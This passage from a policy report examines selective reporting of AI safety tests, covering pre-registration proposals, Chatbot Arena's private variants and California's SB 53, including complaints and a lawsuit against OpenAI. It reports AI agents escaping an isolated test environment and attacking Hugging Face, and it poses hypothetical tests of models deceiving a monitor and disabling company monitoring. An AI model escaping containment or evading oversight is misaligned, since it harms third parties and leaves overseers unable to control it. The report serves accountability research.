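3. **Project plan.** They set a timeline and list the expected outputs. At step 3.2 they file everything so far in a repository that records the date.
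4. **Data collection.** They run pilot tests, document any changes that result, and then run the full experiment.
5. **Analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis, measure its uncertainty and look into unexpected patterns.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They draw conclusions and decide how to communicate them. At step 6.4 they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

For example, a company might want to know whether its customer service bot gives away other people's addresses. By step 3.2, the company might have committed to 500 test conversations, a pass mark of no more than one leak, and a rule for scoring ambiguous answers. If it then ran only 300 conversations, it would have to say so at step 6.4.

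The plan must also name the main result that the evaluation will produce, which Carro and colleagues call an estimator. It is like the primary outcome in a drug trial. For red-teaming, they want the estimator to be the level of risk, based on how likely and how harmful the failures are, instead of the number of failures. That number is easy to manipulate because it depends on how long the testers search.

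Evaluators may file the plan publicly or show it only to people they choose, such as a review board or a trusted outside body. They have the same choice about the final report.

An evaluator could cheat by running the test first and then filing a plan that matches what was done. Carro and colleagues argue that public filing discourages this, because other people can comment on the plan and ask for changes. Even a small required change, such as adding a comparison model or rewording the prompts, can prevent the cheating, because someone who has already collected the data would have to start again. Stage 1 review protects registered reports in the same way.

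This defence works best for slow, expensive tests. If a test takes an hour, the evaluator can accept a reviewer's change and run the test again, already knowing roughly what the result will be. The defence also needs a reviewer with the power to insist on changes, and few outsiders will study a stranger's plan without pay.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six worked examples, including a search for prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods. Five apply it to studies that other researchers had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show how to fill in the steps, but they can't show whether developers who follow the protocol report more of their failures.

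### The twenty tests under PREP-Eval

The developer whose model passed 14 of 20 safety tests could file a public plan for each test at step 3.2. If it then filed closing reports for only 14 of the plans, readers would see which six tests had no report. The developer would also have to explain any change to a pass mark in the closing reports.

The developer could also file a single plan listing all 20 tests. The six omitted tests would then be departures from the plan, and the closing report must explain departures. Readers might find this easier to follow than 20 separate entries.

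If the developer files its plans privately, outsiders can't see them or how they differ from its system card. The developer can then release only the 14 plans that match the card, which makes the card look more rigorous than it would without them.

PREP-Eval also leaves the decision to publish until late. Evaluators decide how and where to communicate their results at step 6.3, after they have analysed the data, whereas a journal commits to publishing a registered report before any data are collected. The protocol's steps include no deadline for the closing report and no penalty for omitting it. A developer could therefore register an evaluation publicly and never report the results, as drug companies could with clinical trials before Congress required them to report.

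Buyers could also press developers to publish their evaluation plans. Carro and colleagues suggest that PREP-Eval could serve as a set of requirements in an evaluation contract. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, could then refuse any test report that came without a public plan. This would still not uncover additional tests that the developer never registered.

### What other proposals would record

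*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes an online tool that gathers published results from leaderboards, company documents and research papers into one format. The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and its contents show how rarely anyone checks a published score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

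A reader could use such a collection to notice that a company had reported a biology benchmark for its last model but not for its new one. The omission would justify questions, but it wouldn't show whether the company had run the test on the new model. Reuel and colleagues left plans out of the tool and assigned them to separate pre-registration systems, because they feared that evaluators would not adopt the tool if it required details they had never published.

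In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set a standard for how developers describe tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report should include, among other things, the exact version of the model, the number of questions, the scoring method, the safeguards in place during the test and a comparison with human performance. Meta's one-sentence account of its weapons-risk tests on Llama 3.1 would fail most of these requirements. But the standard doesn't cover which results to report, so a developer could describe its 14 passes perfectly and leave out its six failures.

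One item in STREAM covers whether the report states what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer pre-registered those conditions. Under the current wording, a developer could apparently satisfy the second part by admitting that it had not pre-registered them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes that developers register four things before they decide to deploy a model: the categories of harm they will test, the lowest rate of harm they want to be able to detect, how they will choose their test prompts, and the rule by which they will decide. The detectable rate is important because a clean result can mean very little. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, the chance that 520 prompts will produce no harmful answers is

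0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 59%.

If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, the developer would need to test about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Registering that rate as the target would therefore let readers see that finding no failures in 520 prompts was far from enough to show that the model met it.

Under Kaur's scheme, readers would notice if a developer registered biological weapons as a category and then said nothing about them, but they might not notice if it ran three biological tests and reported two. A developer could also write its plan after seeing the results and still meet the deadline, because Kaur asks for registration before the deployment decision, which can come weeks after the tests.

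*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep registers of advanced AI models. Developers would have to register each model before releasing it and disclose what evaluations, if any, they had run and the results, but the government would not require particular tests. Most of the information would stay confidential. Developers that broke the rules could be fined a percentage of their turnover, and business customers would have to check a public list to confirm that a model was registered.

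Mandatory disclosure to officials is the only one of these proposals with serious penalties. However, officials would receive the test results after the developer knew them, and without an earlier list of the tests they could not tell whether 14 results were the full set or the developer had left out six. Leaving them out would be illegal, which is a real deterrent, but somebody would still have to discover the omission. The customers' check resembles the medical editors' rule, since both withhold something the registrant wants and take little effort to apply, but a customer could confirm only that an entry existed.

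| Proposal | What it would record | When | Would readers learn of an unreported test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval, filed publicly | Plan and closing report | Before the test and after it | Yes, if the developer had registered it |
| PREP-Eval, filed privately | Plan and closing report | Before the test and after it | Only the people to whom the developer shows the plan |
| Kaur | Harm categories, detectable rates, sampling and decision rules | Before the deployment decision | They would notice a missing category, but perhaps not a missing test |
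| McKernon and colleagues | Models and the results of tests on them | Before release | No, though hiding it from the government would be an offence |
| STREAM | Details of reported tests | With the developer's report | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results | After publication | No, though a gap might raise suspicion |

The last three proposals would not help in the case where one of 20 research teams published an alarming paper, because the other 19 published nothing and had no model to register. A public PREP-Eval registry would help if it were open to academics and they used it.

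### Pre-registration at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described its practice as amounting to pre-registration. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up access to the model. The plan covers the background, tasks, scoring, analysis and the headline claims they expect to make. It also includes guidelines for drawing out the model's abilities, but not the final prompts and settings, which staff work out once they have access.

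AISI says that evaluators often have little time before a model's release, and that having a plan approved in advance lets them start at once and gives senior staff and outside advisers time to find mistakes. It does not list selective reporting among its reasons or mention filing the plans publicly.

The draft report could still discourage selective reporting inside the institute, because a reviewer who had approved a section on cyberattacks would notice if it disappeared from the final version. Outsiders can't make that comparison, since they don't know what the plans contained and see only the results AISI chooses to publish. The excluded prompts and settings also matter, because choices about a model's scaffold can change its safety score.

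### Chatbot Arena's private tests

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows what can happen when a testing platform has a full record of the models it tested but publishes only part of it. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. The scores measure user preference rather than safety, but they are very influential in the industry, so companies have a reason to want good scores, as they do with safety results.

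Companies could also use the site to test unreleased models under code names. Arena had the scores of these private variants, but its public leaderboard listed only publicly available models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the variants on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and submitted four private variants of its own for the study.

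"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted the model variants that other companies tested but did not have their scores. It therefore showed that Meta was free to publish only its best result, but not whether Meta did so.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to find out how much a company could gain this way. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because noise lets a company raise its published score by submitting two copies and publishing only the higher result.

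The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

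The two figures partly measure different things. The simulated variants differed in real quality, so some of the gain came from picking a better model, which Arena considers a benefit of private testing. Arena's figure covers only luck. Cohere's identical copies give a rough check on the luck, because their scores had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 identical copies with independent, normally distributed errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high. More votes would reduce the errors, which fits Arena's lower figure.

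Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of private variants each company could test at once, for example to three. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

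By 30 April 2026, Arena was marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously as preliminary until the model had received enough votes after its release. It also kept a public list of retired models. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or suppress the score. But a company can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. The rules do not require Arena or the company to publish those variants' scores or disclose how many were tested.

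As new votes come in, a model that scored too high by chance will fall back towards its true level. Safety evaluators could similarly repeat a developer's published tests with new prompts. This would expose a lucky pass among the 14 published results, but not the six unpublished failures. Arena could go further by publishing the records it already has, although some companies might then stop bringing it their unreleased models.

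### What counts as one evaluation

A clinical trial takes months or years and starts on a known date, so it is usually clear what counts as one trial. An AI developer can run a test in minutes and repeat it automatically on every new version of a model. A developer that ran 20 tests on 50 versions a day would have 90,000 results after 90 days. A registry with an entry for each result would be too long for anyone to read, so the developer could hide its failures in it, while a single entry for the whole model would let the developer leave out almost anything.

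Storing that many results is feasible. Reuel and colleagues' tool holds more than 100,000, many converted automatically from the output of common testing software. It is harder to design entries that show how many chances the developer had to get the result it published.

Those chances can be unclear even within a single test. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt to break the safeguards, not 100 independent attempts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a single harmful response was enough to count a prompt as one of the four, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. A registry entry would therefore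 need to specify whether its figures are for prompts, responses or whole attempts.

The number of versions matters even more. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a certain test by luck. If the developer tests 27 equally unsafe versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%.

The developer can release that version and truthfully report that it passed. Readers need to know about the other 26 to see how weak the evidence is.

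Carro and colleagues suggest that developers specify in advance which tests they will use to track progress during development and which they will save for the final model. This keeps the daily runs out of the main record and gives the final tests more weight, because the developer has not spent months adjusting the model to pass them. But Carro and colleagues acknowledge that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very quick or routine evaluations, which would include most of the 90,000 runs.

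McKernon and colleagues propose grouping related models into families and letting developers keep information current only for the most capable model on each measure. That would save work, but the most capable model may not have the worst safety results.

### Registering only the tests behind a release decision

A registry could also limit itself to tests that inform a decision to release a model. This would suit the many developers whose safety frameworks already tie particular test results to particular precautions. The developer in the example would register its 20 tests before it had any candidates for release. If it then ran them on 27 candidates, the registry would have 20 entries, and each closing report would give 27 scores. Readers could see at once if the released model had passed a test that most of the other candidates failed.

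The rule's weakness is that the developer decides which tests count. After a bad result, it could claim that the test was only for development and had no influence on the release. Requiring it to label each test in advance would prevent this for planned tests, but not for unplanned findings. If a routine check during training found that the model was lying to its users, that result would fall outside the registry, even though it could matter more than any of the 20 planned results. The rule would need to cover unplanned findings that bear on the release decision, and only someone with access to the company's records could enforce it.

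Staged evaluations raise a similar problem. AISI starts with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, it spends one or two weeks on further work, including some manual testing, and then, if necessary, several weeks on expert red-teaming and possibly uplift studies. A registry that recorded only the last stage would omit the earlier results that led to it, along with every case in which an evaluator should have continued but didn't. Registering the rule for moving to the next stage would fix this without requiring an entry for every quick test.

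The registry should also define "release" broadly enough to include internal use. OpenAI evaluates models before its own employees use them, and a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. If the registry covered only public releases, it would omit any model that a company used internally and never sold.

Even with these gaps, a registry of decision-relevant tests seems more practical than a list of every run. It would be short enough to read, and it would cover the results that developers base their public safety claims on. But it would have to record the number of candidates tested, or it would repeat the problem at Arena.

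### Sealed plans

Some evaluation plans are unsafe to publish because they describe how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Others contain commercial secrets, such as the abilities of an unreleased model. Private filing protects both, but the Open Science Framework, the Center for Open Science's site for filing plans, lets researchers keep a registered plan private for up to four years. A developer that used this delay to hide a model's failed tests would probably have replaced the model by the time the plan became public.

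Sealed filing would prevent developers from choosing when their evaluation plans are disclosed. An independent body would hold the plans, announce immediately how many it had received, and open them on a date fixed in advance. For plans containing commercial secrets, that date could be the day the model goes on sale, when much of the reason for secrecy disappears. Some plans might have to stay sealed because they contain information that would still be dangerous.

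STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, offers a partial solution for tests with details too sensitive to publish. It recommends that developers leave those details out of the public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. This would let readers rely on a test they couldn't inspect. The statement would reveal a missing test only if the independent party knew about every test and said how many results it had received.

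Even the title of a sealed plan can reveal information if no result follows, as Scher warned about his proposed database. The body holding the plans could reduce this risk by publishing the same notice for every sensitive test, saying that it had received the result and would not release it. Readers would not learn whether the model had passed, but the developer could no longer keep the result entirely to itself.

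Such a body would also attract spies and criminals, since it would hold several companies' most sensitive test plans. McKernon and colleagues, who wanted governments to run their confidential registry, acknowledge that governments have failed to protect such information before. In 2015, hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

Instead of handing over its plan, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. When it later released the plan, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the text had not changed. But the developer could file hashes of several plans for the same test and release only the one that suited the result. To prevent this, somebody would have to count the hashes and demand the plan behind each one.

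### Public collections in 2026

It is uncertain whether, by late 2026, anyone had opened a public registry that listed AI evaluations before they began. PREP-Eval did not come with one. Carro and colleagues wrote that a repository of plans and results "will be needed", but left open who would run it. The project's website, *PREP-Eval v1.0* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, announces only a planned collection of sample evaluations for practitioners to learn from.

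AI researchers can already file plans on general sites such as the Open Science Framework, so a public plan may well exist for an individual evaluation. But filing is voluntary, and a reader could not find out by searching the site how many tests a developer had run on a model. Evaluation Cards is closer to a register in scale and is organised by model, but its entries start from published results.

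## California's SB 53

Developers can choose whether to use PREP-Eval and the Open Science Framework, but California law now requires the largest ones to disclose some of their results. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each large developer to publish its own rules for assessing catastrophic risks, follow those rules, and summarise the results when it releases a new model, but it does not set up a registry of tests.

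### What developers must publish

The law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Section 22757.12 contains the main duties. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The company chooses its own approach to each of the ten topics the framework must cover, which include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

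The company must also publish a transparency report before or at the moment it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

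A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not have to report any test results. Their transparency reports cover details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

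Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law but owe nothing under the penalty section.

### The twenty tests under SB 53

Suppose that the developer whose model failed six of its 20 safety tests is a large frontier developer, and that the failures were these:

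| Failed test | What the developer must disclose | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| A. Advice to a user in a mental health crisis | Nothing, because the harm is not catastrophic | Nothing |
| B. Deceiving a monitor, in an experiment outside the framework | Nothing | Nothing |
| C. One of five biological weapons tests under the framework (the model passed four) | A summary of the assessment and its results | Perhaps only the overall conclusion |
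| D. A cyberattack test whose details would help attackers | A summary, which the developer may redact | A note on what kind of information is missing and why |
| E. Disabling the company's own monitoring during internal use | A confidential summary to the state | Probably nothing |
| F. A chemical weapons test that put the model over the framework's danger threshold | A summary of the assessment and its results | The failure |

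Much of what system cards cover is similar to Test A. Hallucinations, bad mental health advice and most deception of users are unlikely to kill 50 people in one incident, so developers can report test results on them as selectively as before. The same is probably true of most prompt injection tests.

How the law treats Test B depends on what the developer chooses to cover in its framework. A framework might name each test in advance, or it might promise only to assess biological risk "with suitable evaluations". With the vaguer wording, outsiders would have no list of 20 tests to compare with the card, and the developer could call an unwelcome test exploratory. It could also change its danger threshold after seeing a result, release the model, and publish the new threshold up to 30 days later. Disclosing the change is better than hiding it, but customers might already be using the model when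 they learned of it.

For test C, the company could write that "the model did not reach our threshold for biological risk", which may be a fair summary of four passes and one failure. SB 53 does not define "summary" or set a minimum level of detail. Meta's single sentence on its weapons-risk tests of Llama 3.1 might have been enough to comply.

The company may redact the details of test D to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but readers would at least know that it had withheld something.

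Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as test E, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A court would probably not require a released model's transparency report to include test E, because legislators removed a requirement to publish these assessments. One could still argue that the report should include it, because the framework must cover internal use and the report must summarise assessments done under the framework. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report.

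A developer could therefore legally publish a card that shows 14 passes, one failure, a redaction and a reassuring sentence about biology. Readers would count 14 passes in 15 tests, or 93%, when the true figure was 14 in 20, or 70%. The gap depends on which tests the model failed, because the law would have required the company to disclose all six failures if they had all resembled test F.

### What limits omission

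The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. If the card claimed that the model had passed every biological test, the claim would be false because of test C. A card that described the four passes but never stated how many tests there were would be harder to judge. The Attorney General could argue that this implies there were no failures. The ban covers statements, and the law does not specify when an omission makes one misleading, so the company could reply that each sentence was true.

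The company could also rely on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It would have to meet both conditions, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. A company that hid test C to protect a launch should fail the good-faith condition, while one that left it out because the software had broken halfway through might qualify for the exception.

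If the company left out test F, the Attorney General would not need to prove that anyone was misled, because failing to publish a compliant report is a separate violation. However, six missing results in one report might count as a single violation, because the penalty applies to the report as a whole.

SB 53 makes redactions easier to investigate than omissions. A developer that redacts a document must describe the type of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the secrecy was justified. The law does not similarly require developers to keep results that never entered a document. A company that wanted to hide test C would therefore do better to leave it out of a summary than to include it and redact it.

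An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a result is missing. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not punish or silence employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

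If the company left out test F, the engineer who ran it could use these protections. Her position would be weaker with test B, because omitting it broke no rule, so she would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger. The protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, but only in anonymous, aggregated form.

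### What the legislature removed

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stronger bill that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had steered through the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the results of their risk assessments and hire an outside auditor, and it would have let the Attorney General request unredacted records. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models, and appointed a working group to propose something better grounded in evidence. The group reported in June 2025.

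In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of the new bill that would have made considerably more information public than the final law does (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the main cuts that followed and attributes them to the concerns of opponents, including business and technology groups.

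| | Earlier drafts in 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Results of any risk assessment under the developer's protocol | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside evaluators | Their results, their access to the model, and any limits on what they could disclose | How far they took part |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
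| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical-incident risk |

Earlier drafts would have required the developer to publish the actual test results, which would have made test C harder to hide and made test E public. Test B would probably have stayed undisclosed, because the drafts also limited disclosure to assessments under the developer's own protocol.

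For selective reporting, the loss of the rules on outside evaluators matters as much as the loss of audits, though it has attracted less attention. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can influence what outside evaluators publish. The July bill would have required developers to disclose any limits they placed on these evaluators. It would also have banned contracts that stopped evaluators from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General. SB 53 gives neither protection to an evaluator who sees that a developer has left a failed test out of a system card.

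The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols. An auditor might well have noticed that the report omitted a biological test the protocol required. The committee delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, so the audits would not have affected any report published so far.

Some late changes made the law stricter. The July bill counted a risk as catastrophic only if it threatened more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. The committee's July summary lists duties to write, implement and publish a safety protocol, and the enacted law adds a duty to comply with it. The main complaints about compliance in 2026 are based on that added duty.

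The committee's argument for transparency reports supports more disclosure than SB 53 requires. The committee cited the working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and warned that uneven model cards can make some models look safer than they are. But the tobacco companies concealed internal research, and SB 53 keeps assessments of internal use confidential and exempts research outside the framework. The legislature justified confidentiality on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for disabling a monitor, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know that a model failed the test.

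### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

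OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the extra safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and its own experts' judgement indicated that the model lacked such autonomy.

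The two sides therefore disagreed more about what OpenAI had promised than about what it had done. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI's answer also depended on a test result that readers could not fully check. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

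OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also describes more ordinary precautions, such as letting users choose which websites the model may visit. These don't settle the dispute, which was about safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

Even if OpenAI's interpretation was right, publishing it alongside the model is like a researcher explaining her pass mark in the same paper as her result. A framework can serve as pre-registration only if its wording is precise, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precision because a vague promise is harder to break. Ambiguity may also help a company defend a disputed statement as reasonable, but the good-faith exception does not cover failures to comply with the framework.

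The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

### The missing risk levels

The Midas Project's next complaint was about missing results. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign each risk a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards.

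According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not publish these levels for any of the major models it released after that: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), published by the Romanian outlet Capital, takes these details from Forlini's (2026) report in Fortune, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and it said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

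This defence may work for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older framework. It works less well for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk separately, so the older ratings could not replace the missing one. Loss of control was also the most awkward of the four subjects for OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a test environment in July.

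Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it assessed loss of control and kept the level private, or never assigned one. If the newer framework binds the company, as the Midas Project believes, either would be a violation, because SB 53 penalises both an incomplete transparency report and a failure to follow the framework. The law could therefore expose a promised test that nobody ran, which a registry cannot do. This requires the company to have made a specific promise. Here, the four named categories and three levels let outsiders notice the gap by reading two public documents. If each of the three models counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

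It is unclear whether anyone had checked all the large developers' transparency reports against the law by late 2026. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI don't show that other companies did better, because the group would have found less to complain about if a developer's framework was vaguer.

### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

Between those two complaints, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston both thought the model behind the attack had met OpenAI's own definition of "critical" cyber capability, which called for special safeguards before development could continue. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that. The model was in internal use, so any assessment of its risks belonged in the confidential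 summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The public had no right to know whether OpenAI had rated the model critical before the attack, or had rated it at all.

The law's rules on incidents may not have covered the attack either. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The July 2025 draft also counted damage to property. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential in any case.

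In August, state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They also quoted a report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. If so, some results may be missing from summaries because nobody read them. Many clinical trial results are missing because of similar neglect, and a ban on misleading statements does little to prevent it.

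California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety while knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these self-reported cases were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

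Bonta also alleged that OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" had kept the full extent of the violations unknown. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports. He also complained that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory shares (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

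The lawsuit is not a clear test of SB 53, because its two claims are public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute on business practices. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation instead of the up to $1 million available under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still support that claim. California had apparently not collected any penalty under SB 53 itself by then. As in the Paxil case, a prosecutor with the power to demand answers obtained information that the published record had not made clear.

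### Who verifies the summaries

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It calls the law "a critical first step" and finds that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Basic choices remained open after a year, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

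Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had judged the same design more harshly a year earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, see the tests behind a summary or order new ones. The first year also went roughly as the group predicted, since the known complaints came from a watchdog reading public documents and the lawsuit followed an incident already in the news.

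The Carnegie authors knew SB 53 and the industry well, though some have since joined organizations with a stake in how the law works. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind the law, has joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

In early 2026 the office had still not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Its first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027 and will be anonymous and aggregated, so it will not help anyone check a particular system card.

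The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53 should be judged by the value of the information in its reports and assessments. By that standard, the frameworks have been useful, because outsiders could hold OpenAI to specific commitments. The summaries of results are harder to judge, since readers still don't know what the companies left out.

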